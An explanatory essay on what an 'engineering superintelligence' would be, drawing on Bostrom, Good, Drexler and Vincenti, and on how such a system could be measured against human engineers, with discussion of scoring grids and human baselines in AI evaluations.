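# Engineering superintelligence: what it would be and how it would be assessed

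## What the term means and where it comes from

An engineering superintelligence is a system that vastly outperforms the best human minds in engineering. It need not excel in other fields, so it might design a turbine that no human team could match but still write dull letters, misjudge people and lose at chess.

The term "engineering superintelligence" comes from *Superintelligence* (2014), the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom's book about machines that exceed human intelligence and the dangers they would bring. In the second chapter, Bostrom tentatively defines a superintelligence as an intellect whose cognitive performance "greatly exceeds" that of humans "in virtually all domains of interest". The chess program Deep Fritz does not qualify, because it is smart only at chess. Bostrom adds that superintelligence within a single domain could still be important, and says he will state the restriction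 whenever he means that kind. He gives the example of an engineering superintelligence, an intellect that "vastly outperforms the best current human minds" in engineering, and returns to the general kind in the next sentence.

So the term began as an example of a naming rule. Bostrom did not say there what counts as engineering, how large a lead must be to count as vast, or exactly which people to compare the system with. He also did not say whether Deep Fritz might count as a "chess superintelligence". The philosophers Erler and Müller (2025), in *AI as IA*, read him as allowing such cases and include the game-playing systems Deep Blue and AlphaZero among them. His general definition is based only on performance, regardless of how the system works or whether it has conscious experience, so a neural network, a simulated brain or a large organisation of programs could all qualify.

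An engineering superintelligence need not be a general superintelligence or an artificial general intelligence (AGI). A general superintelligence is a system that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest, which is what Bostrom means by "superintelligence" without a qualifier. An AGI is a system at roughly human level on most cognitive tasks. Bostrom describes such machines as having common sense and an effective ability to learn, reason and plan across many domains.

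### The older, stricter idea

Half a century before Bostrom, the mathematician I. J. Good, who had been chief statistician in Alan Turing's wartime code-breaking team, set a much harder standard. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because the definition covers all intellectual activities, a machine that far surpassed every engineer but wrote worse poetry than a skilled poet would not qualify. Good expected the machine to translate languages and perhaps to write fine prose and verse at high speed. Yet his best-known inference, that such a machine could design even better machines, depends on only one of those activities, machine design.

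Bostrom's wording has changed over the years. He used "much smarter" in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) and "greatly" or "vastly" in later definitions. His short essay *Superintelligence* (2009), which shares its title with his later book, was closer to Good's definition and required a lead in every significant cognitive domain.

| Definition | Size of the lead | Fields | People it must beat |
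| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good, 1965 | "far surpass" | all intellectual activities | anyone, however clever |
| Bostrom, 2009 essay | "vastly outperforms" | every significant cognitive domain | the best human brains |
| Bostrom, 2014 book, general kind | "greatly exceeds" | virtually all domains of interest | humans |
| Bostrom, 2014 book, engineering kind | "vastly outperforms" | engineering | the best current human minds |

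The engineering definition is narrower than the general one in the same chapter only in its field. If anything, it is more exacting, because "humans" in the general definition could mean ordinary people. Bostrom tightens the general definition in his third chapter, where a superintelligence has to outperform the best current human minds across many very general domains, but he calls the result "still quite vague". The AI researcher Yorick Wilks noted this concession in a lecture, *Danger Ahead With AI* (2019), where he also faulted Bostrom for declaring AI dangerous without a detailed diagnosis of its methods. Restricting the field to engineering does not remove the vagueness.

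### Which engineering, how vast, whose minds

It is hard to say exactly which fields count as engineering, but the choice determines which achievements count as evidence of engineering superintelligence. *MDL Intelligence Distillation* (2015), a report by the nanotechnology theorist K. Eric Drexler on how to use very capable AI safely, reproduces Wikipedia's outline of academic disciplines, which lists engineering among the professions, next to architecture and transportation, and puts computer science with mathematics among the formal sciences. Under this classification, a system that wrote superb software but could not size a steel beam would not be doing engineering, though someone who counts software as engineering would call it a brilliant engineer with a large gap in its skills.

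The word "vastly" distinguishes superintelligence from merely superhuman performance, which is better than every human's at a task by any margin. A program that designed bridges just as strong as the best engineer's but one percent lighter would be superhuman at that task, though not vastly better. Bostrom does not quantify "vastly" in his engineering example, but his remarks about speed, numbers and quality suggest he had very large differences in mind.

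The last phrase, "the best current human minds", sets the comparison with top performers rather than typical practitioners. Human-level AI is usually described by a lower standard. The expert surveys that Bostrom reports asked when a machine would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. To go from that level to superintelligence, a machine would have to outperform more capable people, and by a larger margin.

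The word "minds" is harder to interpret, because no single mind designs an airliner and good engineers do not work unaided. Bostrom mentions that chip manufacturers routinely used automated theorem provers to verify circuit designs before production, so some of the best engineers of 2014 already relied on software that had come out of AI research. A system that easily beats one engineer with a notepad may only match a department that has a simulation cluster, so a fair comparison has to specify who the people are, how many there are, what tools they have and how much time they get.

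The word "current" needs a date. In discussing superintelligent groups, Bostrom ties the threshold to the performance of the early twenty-first century. He points out that the world's population has grown at least a thousandfold since the Pleistocene, and that present-day humanity could look close to superintelligent by the standards of that time. If the threshold for engineering rose over time, a system could stop counting as superintelligent because engineers had improved, perhaps by using that very system. A fixed date avoids this and seems more sensible, but anyone claiming that a system is superintelligent must then say which year's engineers they mean.

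### Faster, more, better

Bostrom distinguishes speed, collective and quality superintelligence. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to his book, illustrates the three forms with a baker, who could improve by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes, or baking better cakes. Bostrom defines the forms for intellects with general abilities. Applying them to engineering requires a fairly harmless adaptation, which is to read "everything a human intellect can do" as "everything an engineer can do".

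A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but faster by something like multiple orders of magnitude. Suppose a pump takes one engineer four years to design, or about 1,000 working days. At a thousandfold speed-up, the same design is ready in a day, but it is no better. In one of Bostrom's illustrations, a mind running at ten thousand times human speed could write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. He also notes that the physical world does not speed up to match. If the pump needs a six-week endurance test, the test still takes six weeks, which is more than a century of thinking time at a thousandfold speed-up. Such a mind would do best with digital objects, so the gain in engineering would be largest where a simulation can replace the physical test.

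A collective superintelligence for engineering might consist of ten thousand designers working on one aircraft, none of them better than a good human engineer. Separate groups would design the wing, the landing gear and the wiring, and they would keep every interface consistent as the design changed. Bostrom thinks collectives excel at problems that split into parts which people can solve in parallel and check independently, such as building a space shuttle. But a superintelligence has to vastly outperform every current cognitive system, and he counts firms as cognitive systems. Large manufacturers already employ thousands of engineers, so these ten thousand designers would have to coordinate far better than a company does. One possible source of that advantage is direct communication, which Good (1962) thought could let machines act as a single machine, while human committees have to rely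 on the slow medium of speech.

In the discussion under the reading-group guide, a commenter, PhilGoetz, argued that extra minds hardly help at all. From four lists of significant advances, he found that advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, while the number of scientists rose by about as much, which would leave the total flat. He blamed poor organisation, saying that the scientific community cannot absorb most of what it produces. This is weak evidence, since he had not published the counts and was guessing the growth in scientists from the growth in journals. Another commenter, who had worked on graphene, thought results get harder to obtain as the easy ones are used up. The first graphene experiments needed a sheet of the material and a few wires, while later ones needed carefully stacked layers. If this growing difficulty is the main cause,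 the flat total reflects harder problems and doesn't show whether extra minds help. Both explanations concern human scientists, and machines might communicate much more easily. Even so, both explanations make it unwise to infer the output of ten thousand designers by multiplying the output of one.

The guide also argues that a comparable speed intelligence can do anything a collective can, at least as well. Ten people searching for the same fact finish only a bit sooner than one person, whereas one person working ten times as fast finishes in a tenth of the time. The fast mind never has to divide the task or explain itself to colleagues. A group brings varied knowledge and approaches, but a single fast system could try different approaches one after another.

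Quality superintelligence is the least clear form, as Bostrom admits, because nobody has experience of minds above the top of the human range. He describes it as at least as far above human intelligence as human intelligence is above that of elephants, dolphins or chimpanzees. The problems that would need it have many interdependencies and no steps that can be verified separately. In engineering, it would mean producing a design that no human team would reach. Hypersonic aircraft, Drexler's example of a task for a superintelligent specialist, illustrate the difficulty because their structural, mechanical, thermal and aerodynamic problems have to be solved together. Friction heats the skin, the heat distorts it, and the distortion changes the airflow and therefore the heating. A human organisation gives each discipline to a separate group, and the groups pass results back and forth until the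 design is acceptable. Bostrom puts human working memory at four or five chunks of information and suggests that a machine with a larger one might grasp intuitively what people can only work through piece by piece. Such a machine might find a shape that avoids most of the conflicts between disciplines, which a thousand extra engineers might never have found.

These forms of superintelligence would leave different evidence. A lead in speed would not show in the finished pump, because a slower team would have produced the same one. A lead in quality would show in the pump, but it would be hard to prove that no human team would have designed it, because that is a claim about something that did not happen. Bostrom expects the forms to converge in the long run, because a superintelligence of any form could develop the technology to create the others.

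### Learning and competence

Drexler thinks that definitions like Good's blur the distinction between the ability to learn and the ability to perform tasks. People call infants intelligent because of how they learn, even though infants have almost none of an adult's skills. He uses "superintelligence" for both superhuman learning ability and the superhuman competence that results from it, and warns that calling a system superintelligent in his sense does not imply that it has any particular competence. In a later EA Global talk, *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018), he contrasted general learning with universal competence and discussed Bostrom's definition alongside Good's.

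His 2015 report describes how an AI could have superhuman learning ability without competence. An AI that can write other AI systems would be asked to produce the smallest system that still learns superbly when taught. (The "MDL" of the title is minimum description length, the measure of size.) Since every stored fact adds to the length, the process would drop vocabulary, chemistry, biology and anything else that a teacher can easily supply later. The result would be a superhuman learner with almost no competence, except perhaps in something like logic and mathematics. It could not design a steel bracket, for example, because it would not know what steel is.

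Developers could then train a copy of that learner narrowly in aircraft design and shrink it a second time, keeping only what the specialty needs. The second shrinking can remove the ability to learn, or operators can restart the system from the same stored state before every job so that nothing carries over. Either way, the specialist could design hypersonic aircraft better than any human team and never improve. It would have superhuman competence without superhuman learning, or without any lasting learning.

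Drexler proposed a method but reported no experiment. He assumed an AI already on the threshold of rapid self-improvement, and it is an open question whether the shrinking would work as cleanly as he hoped. The distinction does not depend on the method, though. As he pointed out, deep learning systems in 2015 already had compact specifications and got most of their content from training data.

In engineering, "competence without learning" is a matter of degree, because design work involves some learning on the job. When a prototype cracks, the designer has to take in the result and change the part. A specialist that forgets everything between jobs must still be able to do this within a job, or it would be a poor engineer. Drexler's sketch of an engineering system also includes a catalogue of successful designs, which lets the whole system accumulate experience while its individual components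 stay fixed.

Bostrom uses the verb "outperforms" for the engineering case, so the term refers to current competence rather than the ability to learn. A superhuman learner that has never seen an engineering textbook is not an engineering superintelligence, even if a week of teaching would make it one. A superhuman specialist that can no longer learn does qualify, at least until new alloys and building codes make its knowledge outdated. A test score measures only what a system can do when tested, so a fast learner's poor score may be out of date within a month.

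## What engineering consists of, and how broad a domain it is

Engineering includes construction and operation as well as design. Vincenti (1990), in *What Engineers Know and How They Know It*, quotes the British engineer G. F. C. Rogers, who defined engineering as organising the design and construction of anything artificial that "transforms the physical world around us to meet some recognized need". Vincenti added operation to this definition. A system that only produced designs would therefore do only part of the job, though many engineers regard design as the central part and Vincenti's book is almost entirely about it. Because Rogers's definition requires transforming the physical world, it may also exclude software that controls nothing physical.

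### One aircraft, from request to repair

Suppose a flying school asks for a cheap two-seat aircraft for beginners. The engineer first has to find out what the school needs. Customers usually focus on one or two features and can't spell out the rest, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Technology*. The school may not think to mention that its students land hard or that its runway is grass. The engineer has to ask, then turn the answers into requirements precise enough to check, such as a landing gear that survives touchdown at a stated speed. This takes knowledge of flying schools as well as of aircraft. The requirements also determine much of the price. Mason (2008), in *Introduction to Airplane Design*, a set of lecture slides from Virginia Tech, blames high costs on them more than on foolish early designers.

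Next, designers choose a concept, which includes deciding whether the wing goes above or below the cabin and whether to use a piston engine or an electric motor. They have little data at this point, so they need judgement and a good memory for what has worked before. Mason remarks that companies usually put their best people on this stage. Embry-Riddle's *Principles of Flight Vehicle Design*, an aerospace textbook, stresses that these early choices limit what is feasible more than any later ones, and that designers cannot freely adjust them afterwards.

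Analysts then calculate whether the wing will hold, how the aircraft will behave at low speed and how much fuel it will burn. They need mathematics, physics and a sense of which simplifications are safe. The answers depend on each other. A stronger landing gear weighs more, the extra weight requires a larger wing, and the larger wing adds weight and drag, which requires a bigger engine. The Embry-Riddle textbook lists weight growth among the common ways designs fail, and warns that skill in analysis does not guarantee a viable aircraft.

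Detailed design specifies every bracket, cable and rivet. According to the National Academies, which advise the US government on science and engineering, large aircraft projects freeze the overall configuration and then add many more staff. Separate groups of 10 to 50 designers work on the wing, the tail, the fuselage and other components, and each group has matching teams of analysts. A two-seater needs far fewer people but just as much care because, as the home-builders' magazine Kitplanes warns, poor detail design can ruin a good concept. A few degrees of wing twist can greatly affect performance.

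Manufacture takes knowledge of tools, materials and suppliers. A part that looks fine on a screen may have a bolt that no spanner can reach. Testers have to imagine conditions under which the aircraft might fail and then create them safely. Faults that aren't found until the flight tests are expensive, because fixing them means changing existing parts or tooling. Kitplanes says that teams in this position resort to patches, which almost always hurt performance. Once the school is flying the aircraft, mechanics have to work out why an engine runs rough on cold mornings and decide whether a small crack can wait until the next inspection.

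Engineers move back and forth between these stages. Vincenti describes designers who lay out a device, check it by calculation or experiment, and change it if it doesn't do the job, as early versions often don't. After a failed test, the team may return to the specifications and sometimes to the requirements.

### Why the work is hard to score

People facing complicated problems rarely find the best option and usually stop at one that is good enough. Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, called this satisficing in *The Sciences of the Artificial* (Simon, 1996). An option satisfices if it meets the chooser's aspirations on every dimension. If no option does, the chooser keeps searching and gradually lowers those aspirations until an option meets them. Simon was writing about people and business firms, but the training aircraft fits his description because the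 team stops once the design is cheap enough, slow enough on landing and tough enough.

An existing aircraft is therefore a design its makers accepted, and they might have made it much better with another year of work. An AI system that improves on it by five percent may only have continued working on the design after the humans stopped.

Optimising, unlike satisficing, requires a common measure for all the options. Engineers can get one by simplifying the problem until a computer can find the exact optimum. Simon warned that this solution is rarely optimal in the real world, though it is often satisfactory. A system could therefore achieve the best possible score on the simplified problem while its solutions were only satisfactory in practice.

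There may be no common measure that satisfies every reasonable demand. Suppose the school compares three aircraft, A, B and C. On price, the order from best to worst is A, B, C. On range it is B, C, A, and on toughness it is C, A, B. A beats B on two of the three criteria, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two, so no aircraft beats both of the others on a majority of criteria. The philosopher Maarten Franssen argued in 2005 that choosing a design has the same structure as an election in which the criteria are the voters. Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem of 1950 then applies. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this means that no method of combining the criteria can meet a certain set of conditions for generality and rationality. The school can still choose by weighting the criteria, but another school with different weights might buy a different aircraft, and neither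 would be making an engineering mistake.

How well a score works also depends on how new the device is. In what Vincenti calls normal design, engineers know from the start how the device works and what it usually looks like. Before the turbojet, an aircraft-engine designer took for granted a four-stroke petrol engine, and even the arrangement of the cylinders followed from the choice of air or liquid cooling. The task was to increase power or reduce weight and fuel consumption. In radical design, such as the first turbojets, engineers largely don't know how to arrange the device or even how it will work, and they aim for something that works well enough to deserve further development.

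Normal design is easier to score than radical design because there is a previous model to compare with. It also makes up by far the larger part of everyday engineering, and Vincenti insists that it can be highly creative. But a system could be vastly superhuman at normal design, and make every piston engine lighter, without inventing the jet engine. Radical designs can also look bad when compared with earlier models. A first turbojet that wears out in hours would score worse on durability than a mature piston engine. Vincenti admits that there are middle levels of novelty, so not all engineering fits neatly into the two kinds. Still, the best human engineers include the people who invented the jet engine, and it would be odd to call a system that could only refine existing designs an engineering superintelligence.

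Some problems have no agreed statement. The planning theorists Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber called them "wicked" problems in 1973. For example, people in a town may complain about traffic at its river crossing. Drivers want a second bridge, shopkeepers want customers to keep passing their doors, and people who live by the river want less noise. An engineering firm can design an excellent bridge, but it might draw in more cars, and a bus lane might have served the town better. There is no correct answer to judge the bridge against, because people in such cases are unhappy with a situation but can't say what would satisfy them, and the solution may not be a new object.

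Whether this counts against an engineering system depends on who should set the goals. If engineers only supply means, the client or society decides what is needed, and engineering begins with the list of requirements. A system that designs superb bridges for towns that don't need them would then have no engineering weakness. *The Design Process* contrasts Simon's account with that of Louis Bucciarelli, who sees design as partly a negotiation among the people with a stake in the result. If he is right, a system that cannot negotiate lacks part of the skill. Bucciarelli's account seems closer to the flying school's case, where much of the engineer's early work is working out with the client what the client wants.

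Engineers also rely on knowledge that they cannot fully put into words. In one of Vincenti's case studies, the mechanics who fitted flush rivets, which sit level with an aircraft's skin, developed a feel for how much pressure to apply. Chip designers have unwritten knowledge too, according to *Academia x Industry* (2026), a paper by Lee, Zhang and other chip specialists at Meta, New York University and Stanford. A team may know why one signal is exempt from a timing rule, or how to work around a power problem on a particular manufacturing process, without having recorded it anywhere. Lee, Zhang and colleagues argue that no improvement in AI models can recover such knowledge if nobody writes it down. This seems too strong, because engineers learned these things from experience, and a system with simulators and test chips could learn some of them the same way. Unwritten knowledge still makes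 scoring harder, because an examiner who doesn't know a rule can't see that a design breaks it.

Much know-how is explicit, however. Stacey, Eckert and colleagues (2025), in *Methods as a form of engineering knowledge*, argue that Vincenti's list of what engineers know has no proper place for methods, meaning procedures that engineers can state and teach. They add that companies now put more of their practice into formal methods than in the late 1980s. In failure modes and effects analysis, for example, engineers assess how likely each possible failure is, how severe it would be and how they would detect it. It is easy to check whether a team followed this procedure, but much harder to check whether it thought of the right failures, which depends on the team's knowledge and skill.

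### From placing blocks on a chip to engineering as a whole

The phrase "superhuman at engineering" can refer to domains of very different sizes. One of the smallest is a single task in chip design, deciding where to put each of a chip's blocks, such as memories and processor cores. Good positions keep the wires short and leave enough room for them. Software can estimate both for any layout, so "superhuman" has a fairly clear meaning here. Given the same blocks and rules, a superhuman system finds layouts that score better on these estimates than any person's.

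Designing a whole chip also involves deciding what the chip should do, writing its logic, checking that logic and approving the result for production. Speed, power consumption and area trade off against each other, so the fastest chip may be useless in a phone. Software can settle some questions exactly, such as whether two versions of a circuit behave identically, but others need judgement. Lee and colleagues mention whether a timing margin is reasonable and whether it is acceptable to waive a design-rule violation. At this level, "superhuman" means producing chips that serve their purpose better than those of the best teams, and experts could disagree about that far more easily than about the length of a wire.

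Electrical engineering also covers power grids, motors and antennas. The best chip designer and the best substation designer are different people, so testing a claim of superintelligence across the whole branch requires comparisons with many different experts. Engineering as a whole also includes bridges, chemical plants and aircraft, as well as the task of deciding which branch should solve a problem. If a machine shakes too much, engineers could stiffen its frame or fit a motor that counteracts the shaking, and a specialist in one approach may not seriously consider the other.

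An AI could be called "superhuman" at engineering because it designs one component better than people do or because it improves whole systems better than they do. *Develop AI Agents for System Engineering in Factorio* (Kant, 2025) cites the design of certain circuits in graphics processors as a case where AI has outperformed human engineers. A few lines later, it discusses superhuman "system engineering", which might help to expand clean energy and secure water supplies. Its human examples of that skill are Apple's replacement of Intel's chips with its own and SpaceX's reusable rockets, in which teams improved an entire system over many rounds. The paper does not treat the circuit result as proof of the larger skill, and it calls for developers to train and test AI on whole systems, starting with Factorio, a video game about building automated factories. But a reader who saw only the word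 "superhuman" could easily mistake a better circuit for most of the progress needed to build a better power grid.

Success at one level doesn't guarantee success at a broader or narrower one. A program that only places blocks on a chip can't design an antenna. Conversely, a system could be superhuman at designing whole chips but mediocre at placing blocks if it left the placing to an ordinary program.

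### Whether any one person is good at engineering

At the widest level, the human to beat may not exist. Lee and colleagues name seven areas of chip design, from computer architecture to analogue circuits, and report that practitioners typically specialise in one or a few. A verification engineer, who checks that a design matches its specification, can't simply become a firmware engineer or a power architect "without some effort". (The paper also uses the word "superintelligence", but for a human designer whom AI tools enable to work outside their own specialty.)

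This is the opinion of experienced practitioners, who did not measure how well anyone performed after changing roles, and "some effort" is a mild phrase. But these specialists all work on the same kind of product. If moving between roles on one chip project takes retraining, moving from chips to bridges must take much more. Even a distinguished career can be narrow. Vincenti wrote that he had never attempted to design an aeroplane in his career as a research engineer, although he produced knowledge for people who did.

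The best counterexample is the chief designer, such as Kelly Johnson, a highly innovative American aircraft designer discussed in Vincenti's book. A chief designer needs to know enough about every branch to choose a concept and notice when two groups' work conflicts. That is perhaps the closest thing to being good at engineering in general, but a chief designer still depends on specialists for most of the work and would do worse than them in their own fields.

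### A grid of 35 cells

A simple example shows the problem with a single verdict. It divides engineering into five branches, and each branch into the seven stages that the training aircraft went through. In each of the 35 cells, a score of 1 means work as good as that of the best human specialists, 10 means work ten times as good, and 0.5 means work half as good. The example assumes that every stage can be scored this way, which is doubtful for repair. An imaginary system is superhuman in six cells: analysis in all five branches, and detailed design in electrical engineering.

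| Stage | Civil | Mechanical | Electrical | Chemical | Software |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finding out what is wanted | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Choosing a concept | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Analysis | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Detailed design | 0.5 | 0.5 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Manufacture | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Testing | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Operation and repair | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

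The average is (6 × 10 + 29 × 0.5) / 35, or about 2.1. By this rule the system is more than twice as good as the best engineers, although it scores below them in 29 cells. The result depends heavily on how high the six best scores are. If they were 3 instead of 10, the average would be 0.93, which is below the human level. The result also depends on the type of average. The geometric mean, under which a doubling in one cell cancels a halving in another, is 0.84 for the scores in the table.

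If the system is graded on its weakest essential cell, it scores 0.5 and fails. If it is graded on the share of cells it wins, it scores 6 out of 35, or 17 percent, which seems like the score of a specialist with a few outstanding skills.

The weakest-cell rule best matches how projects succeed or fail, because a brilliant stress analysis can't make up for a badly made wing. It is essentially satisficing applied to the system itself, since every skill has to be good enough, and unlike the average it doesn't need a common measure for very different skills. Suppose the system improved from 0.5 to 1 in all of its weak cells. The average would rise only from 2.1 to 2.5, and the share of cells in which it beats the specialists would stay at 17 percent. Yet a system that used to do most of a project badly could now complete one, and only the weakest-cell rule would rate it differently.

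A calculation by Lee and colleagues illustrates how much the remaining stages can limit the gain from speeding up one. They use a 2019 study of 5,928 software developers at Microsoft, who spent about 44 percent of their time on coding, testing and other tasks that AI can speed up. If AI made those tasks ten times faster, the whole job would go only about 1.66 times as fast, because the other 56 percent of the work would take as long as before. Even if those tasks took no time at all, the job would go less than 1.8 times as fast. Much of the remaining time went on meetings and email, which a machine doing the entire job might not need, so the limit applies mainly to a machine that works inside a human team.

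The weakest-cell rule is also hard to apply, because someone has to decide which cells are essential. A system without hands would fail at manufacture if that meant welding, but so would many engineers, who leave that to welders. It seems fair to count planning the manufacture but not the physical labour.

Counting cells is simple, but it doesn't show where the wins are. A second system could score 10 at every stage of electrical engineering except operation and repair, and 0.5 everywhere else. It would have the same average, weakest score and 17 percent share of wins as the first system. But it would be close to a domain-specific superintelligence for electrical engineering, while the first system is below human level at most stages of every branch. The share also depends on how finely the grid is divided. If electrical engineering were split into seven branches, about as many as Lee and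 colleagues' areas of chip design, the second system would win 42 of 77 cells, or 55 percent, without having improved.

A single human would have a low average on this grid. A specialist who scores 1 in two cells and 0.1 in the other 33 averages 0.15. A machine that scored 0.5 in every cell would average more than three times that, and would be a broader engineer than any human. But it would still score below each cell's specialists, so a client with a difficult bridge would do better to hire a bridge specialist.

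A sensible requirement for calling a system superintelligent at "engineering", without qualification, would be that it at least matches the best specialists in every essential cell and far surpasses them in most of those cells. A system that falls short can still deserve a label such as "superhuman at structural analysis", provided that whoever makes the claim says which cells it covers.

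## How far ahead, and of which engineers

The same machine can count as a superintelligence or just a fast assistant, depending on which engineers it has to beat and how large a lead counts as vast.

### One engineer, a team or a firm

Suppose a van maker wants a lighter gearbox. A good engineer working alone cuts its weight by 6 percent in a week. A team of ten cuts it by 15 percent in three months, and a firm that has made gearboxes for decades cuts it by 22 percent in a year, using its own test rigs and records of past failures. An AI system cuts it by 20 percent in a day. The system beats the lone engineer and the team on both weight and time, but the firm's gearbox is still lighter. These figures are invented, but real results also often improve with more people, time and equipment. A tester can therefore make a system look superhuman by comparing it with engineers who have few enough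 resources.

The human standard in *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report written mostly at Google DeepMind, is the best that a large and well-coordinated group could achieve, whether through its best member or through a team of the ideal size. This suits engineering because the ideal size varies with the job. A hundred people would hinder each other in designing a bracket, but an airliner needs a large team. In practice, a sensible standard is whoever a demanding client would hire, which means one specialist for the bracket and a manufacturer for the airliner.

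Some forecasters already use a whole staff as the standard. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which forecasts AI progress, includes a milestone called the automated coder. A company trying to build AGI could replace all its programmers with this system and progress as fast as it would with human programmers who had no AI. In 2026 the AI Futures Project restated the milestone as the point at which such a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI. This version relies on the company's preference, so it needs no scale of programming quality. But that preference only shows that the AI is worth more to the company than the engineers are, perhaps partly because it costs less.

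The engineers' tools matter as much as their number. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot study by an organisation that evaluates AI models, people had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster, using one of two randomly assigned Anthropic models. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what people with the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The two models came out a few months apart, so if engineers may use current AI tools, a threshold not tied to a fixed date could rise noticeably within a year.

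A fair comparison has to bar engineers from using the system under test. Otherwise they could hardly lose to it, because they could give it the job and hand in the result. Testers disagree about whether to allow weaker AI tools. According to *weirdml time horizons*, METR let people use language models in one set of machine-learning research tasks, while the estimates for another benchmark, WeirdML, assume a median AI researcher with no AI help.

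*TasteVal* (2026), which tests how well AI systems choose and interpret experiments, compares them with human experts who used the same AI programmer but had to plan the experiments and interpret the results without AI. This is a good compromise because it isolates the skill being tested. An engineering version could let people use AI to draw parts and set up simulations but require them to choose the design concept themselves.

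### Finding people and getting their best work

A human baseline is the human result that testers compare with the AI's. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. That makes sense for studying the full range of human abilities but would be useless for engineering. Most people in such a sample could not size a steel beam, so an ordinary program would look superhuman.

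*TasteVal* aimed for a much higher human baseline. It recruited 24 people with research experience directly related to its tasks, who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, NVIDIA and Oxford. Each was paid to study the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours before starting. At least two experts attempted each task, with the same time and computing budget, and the best attempt became the baseline.

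Even this can fall well short of the best human minds. If testers draw two people at random from a pool of qualified experts, the chance that at least one is in the top tenth is only 19 percent (1 − 0.9²), and the chance that at least one is in the top hundredth is about 2 percent. To include such people, testers would need many more attempts or a good way to identify them in advance.

METR's baselines come from less exceptional people. Its best-known measure, the time horizon, is the length of task that a system completes with 50% success, measured by how long the task takes skilled humans. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, these humans are contracted professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average. They usually get the same instructions and tools as the AI, and METR asks them to work as fast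 as they can. They are skilled, but five years is early in an engineering career. The gap between them and more exceptional engineers matters more as AI improves. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models are advancing fast in abilities relevant to AI research and that these abilities are getting harder to measure.

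The contractors also start without background knowledge. METR compares them to new hires and says its figures probably overstate how long an expert would need. An engineer who has spent ten years on one jet engine already knows which bearing runs hot and why an earlier fix failed, while a newcomer might need a week to find out. If the newcomer's time is used as the human baseline, an AI system gets credit for beating a week of work that the experienced engineer would not need to do.

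Other errors make the human times too short. METR takes the geometric mean of only the successful attempts. Suppose five people try a task, two finish in 4 and 6 hours, and the other three are still working when the test stops at 8 hours. The mean is 4.9 hours, although most of the group needed more than 8. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, by someone who wrote one of METR's tasks, raises this problem. The contributor also distrusts the times for tasks that no contractor finished. For one of these, METR relied mainly on the hours reported by a tester whom the contributor had recruited. Both of them earned more if the number was higher, which is a poor incentive even though the contributor insists that the report was honest.

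*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) estimated how much such choices matter. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the models' time horizons by 28 to 47 percent. If METR's people were consistently faster or slower than intended, by as much as individuals typically differ, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time of the horizons changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. Flawed baselines therefore weaken claims about how good a system is now, including claims of superintelligence, more than they weaken claims about how fast systems are improving.

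Poor motivation can distort a comparison far more than this. The LessWrong post *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* compares Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 directly with METR's contractors. Both succeed less often as tasks get longer, and the post's author calculated that the contractors become more reliable than the model only on tasks longer than 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years. When the author assumed that well-motivated people would do about twice as well on the longest tasks, that threshold fell to 35.9 minutes. The model's success rate declines with task length at nearly the same rate as the contractors', so a small change in either greatly changes the threshold. The author does not take the larger figure literally and wants better human baselines.

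*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI in chemistry and biology, treats getting people's best work as part of the test. People can score too low if they lack time, suitable tools or a financial reward, just as a model can if testers prompt it badly. The standard requires testers to report at least how long people had and what resources they could use.

Many testers report far less. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited reports on 101 benchmarks for AI systems that interpret images. Only 49 included a human baseline, and only one of those stated a time limit. The audit did not cover engineering tests, but leaving out the time limit would be worse there, because an engineer can design a very different gearbox in a year than in a week.

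### Published thresholds

Several authors have proposed thresholds for how far above people a superintelligence must be. Some of these thresholds work for a single field, while others assume a general system and must be changed to fit engineering.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, grades a machine's performance within one domain. A subhuman machine does worse than most people, and a par-human one does about as well as most. A weakly superhuman machine beats all people most of the time and most people all of the time. A strongly superhuman one beats everyone by a significant margin, and an optimal one performs so well that no improvement is possible. He holds that a general superintelligence must reach one of the top two grades in every cognitive domain. The grades apply to engineering unchanged. "Strongly superhuman" is close to Bostrom's "vastly outperforms", but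 "a significant margin" is no more precise than "vastly".

*Levels of AGI* (Morris et al., 2024) grades both narrow and general AI systems by percentile. A competent system performs at least as well as the median skilled adult, an expert system reaches the 90th percentile, a virtuoso system reaches the 99th, and a superhuman system outperforms everyone. For structural engineering, the test could rank a system among a thousand practising engineers, and about ten of them would still rank above a virtuoso system. The scale doesn't measure how far ahead a superintelligence is, because a system that beats all thousand by one percent gets the same grade as one that beats them a hundredfold. The grade also depends on the task chosen. *What is AI superintelligence?*, from the Australian research centre ADM+S, gives the example of the image generator DALL-E. It might count as a virtuoso because 99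 percent of people could not draw its pictures, or as merely "emerging", the lowest AI level, because it drew people with deformed hands.

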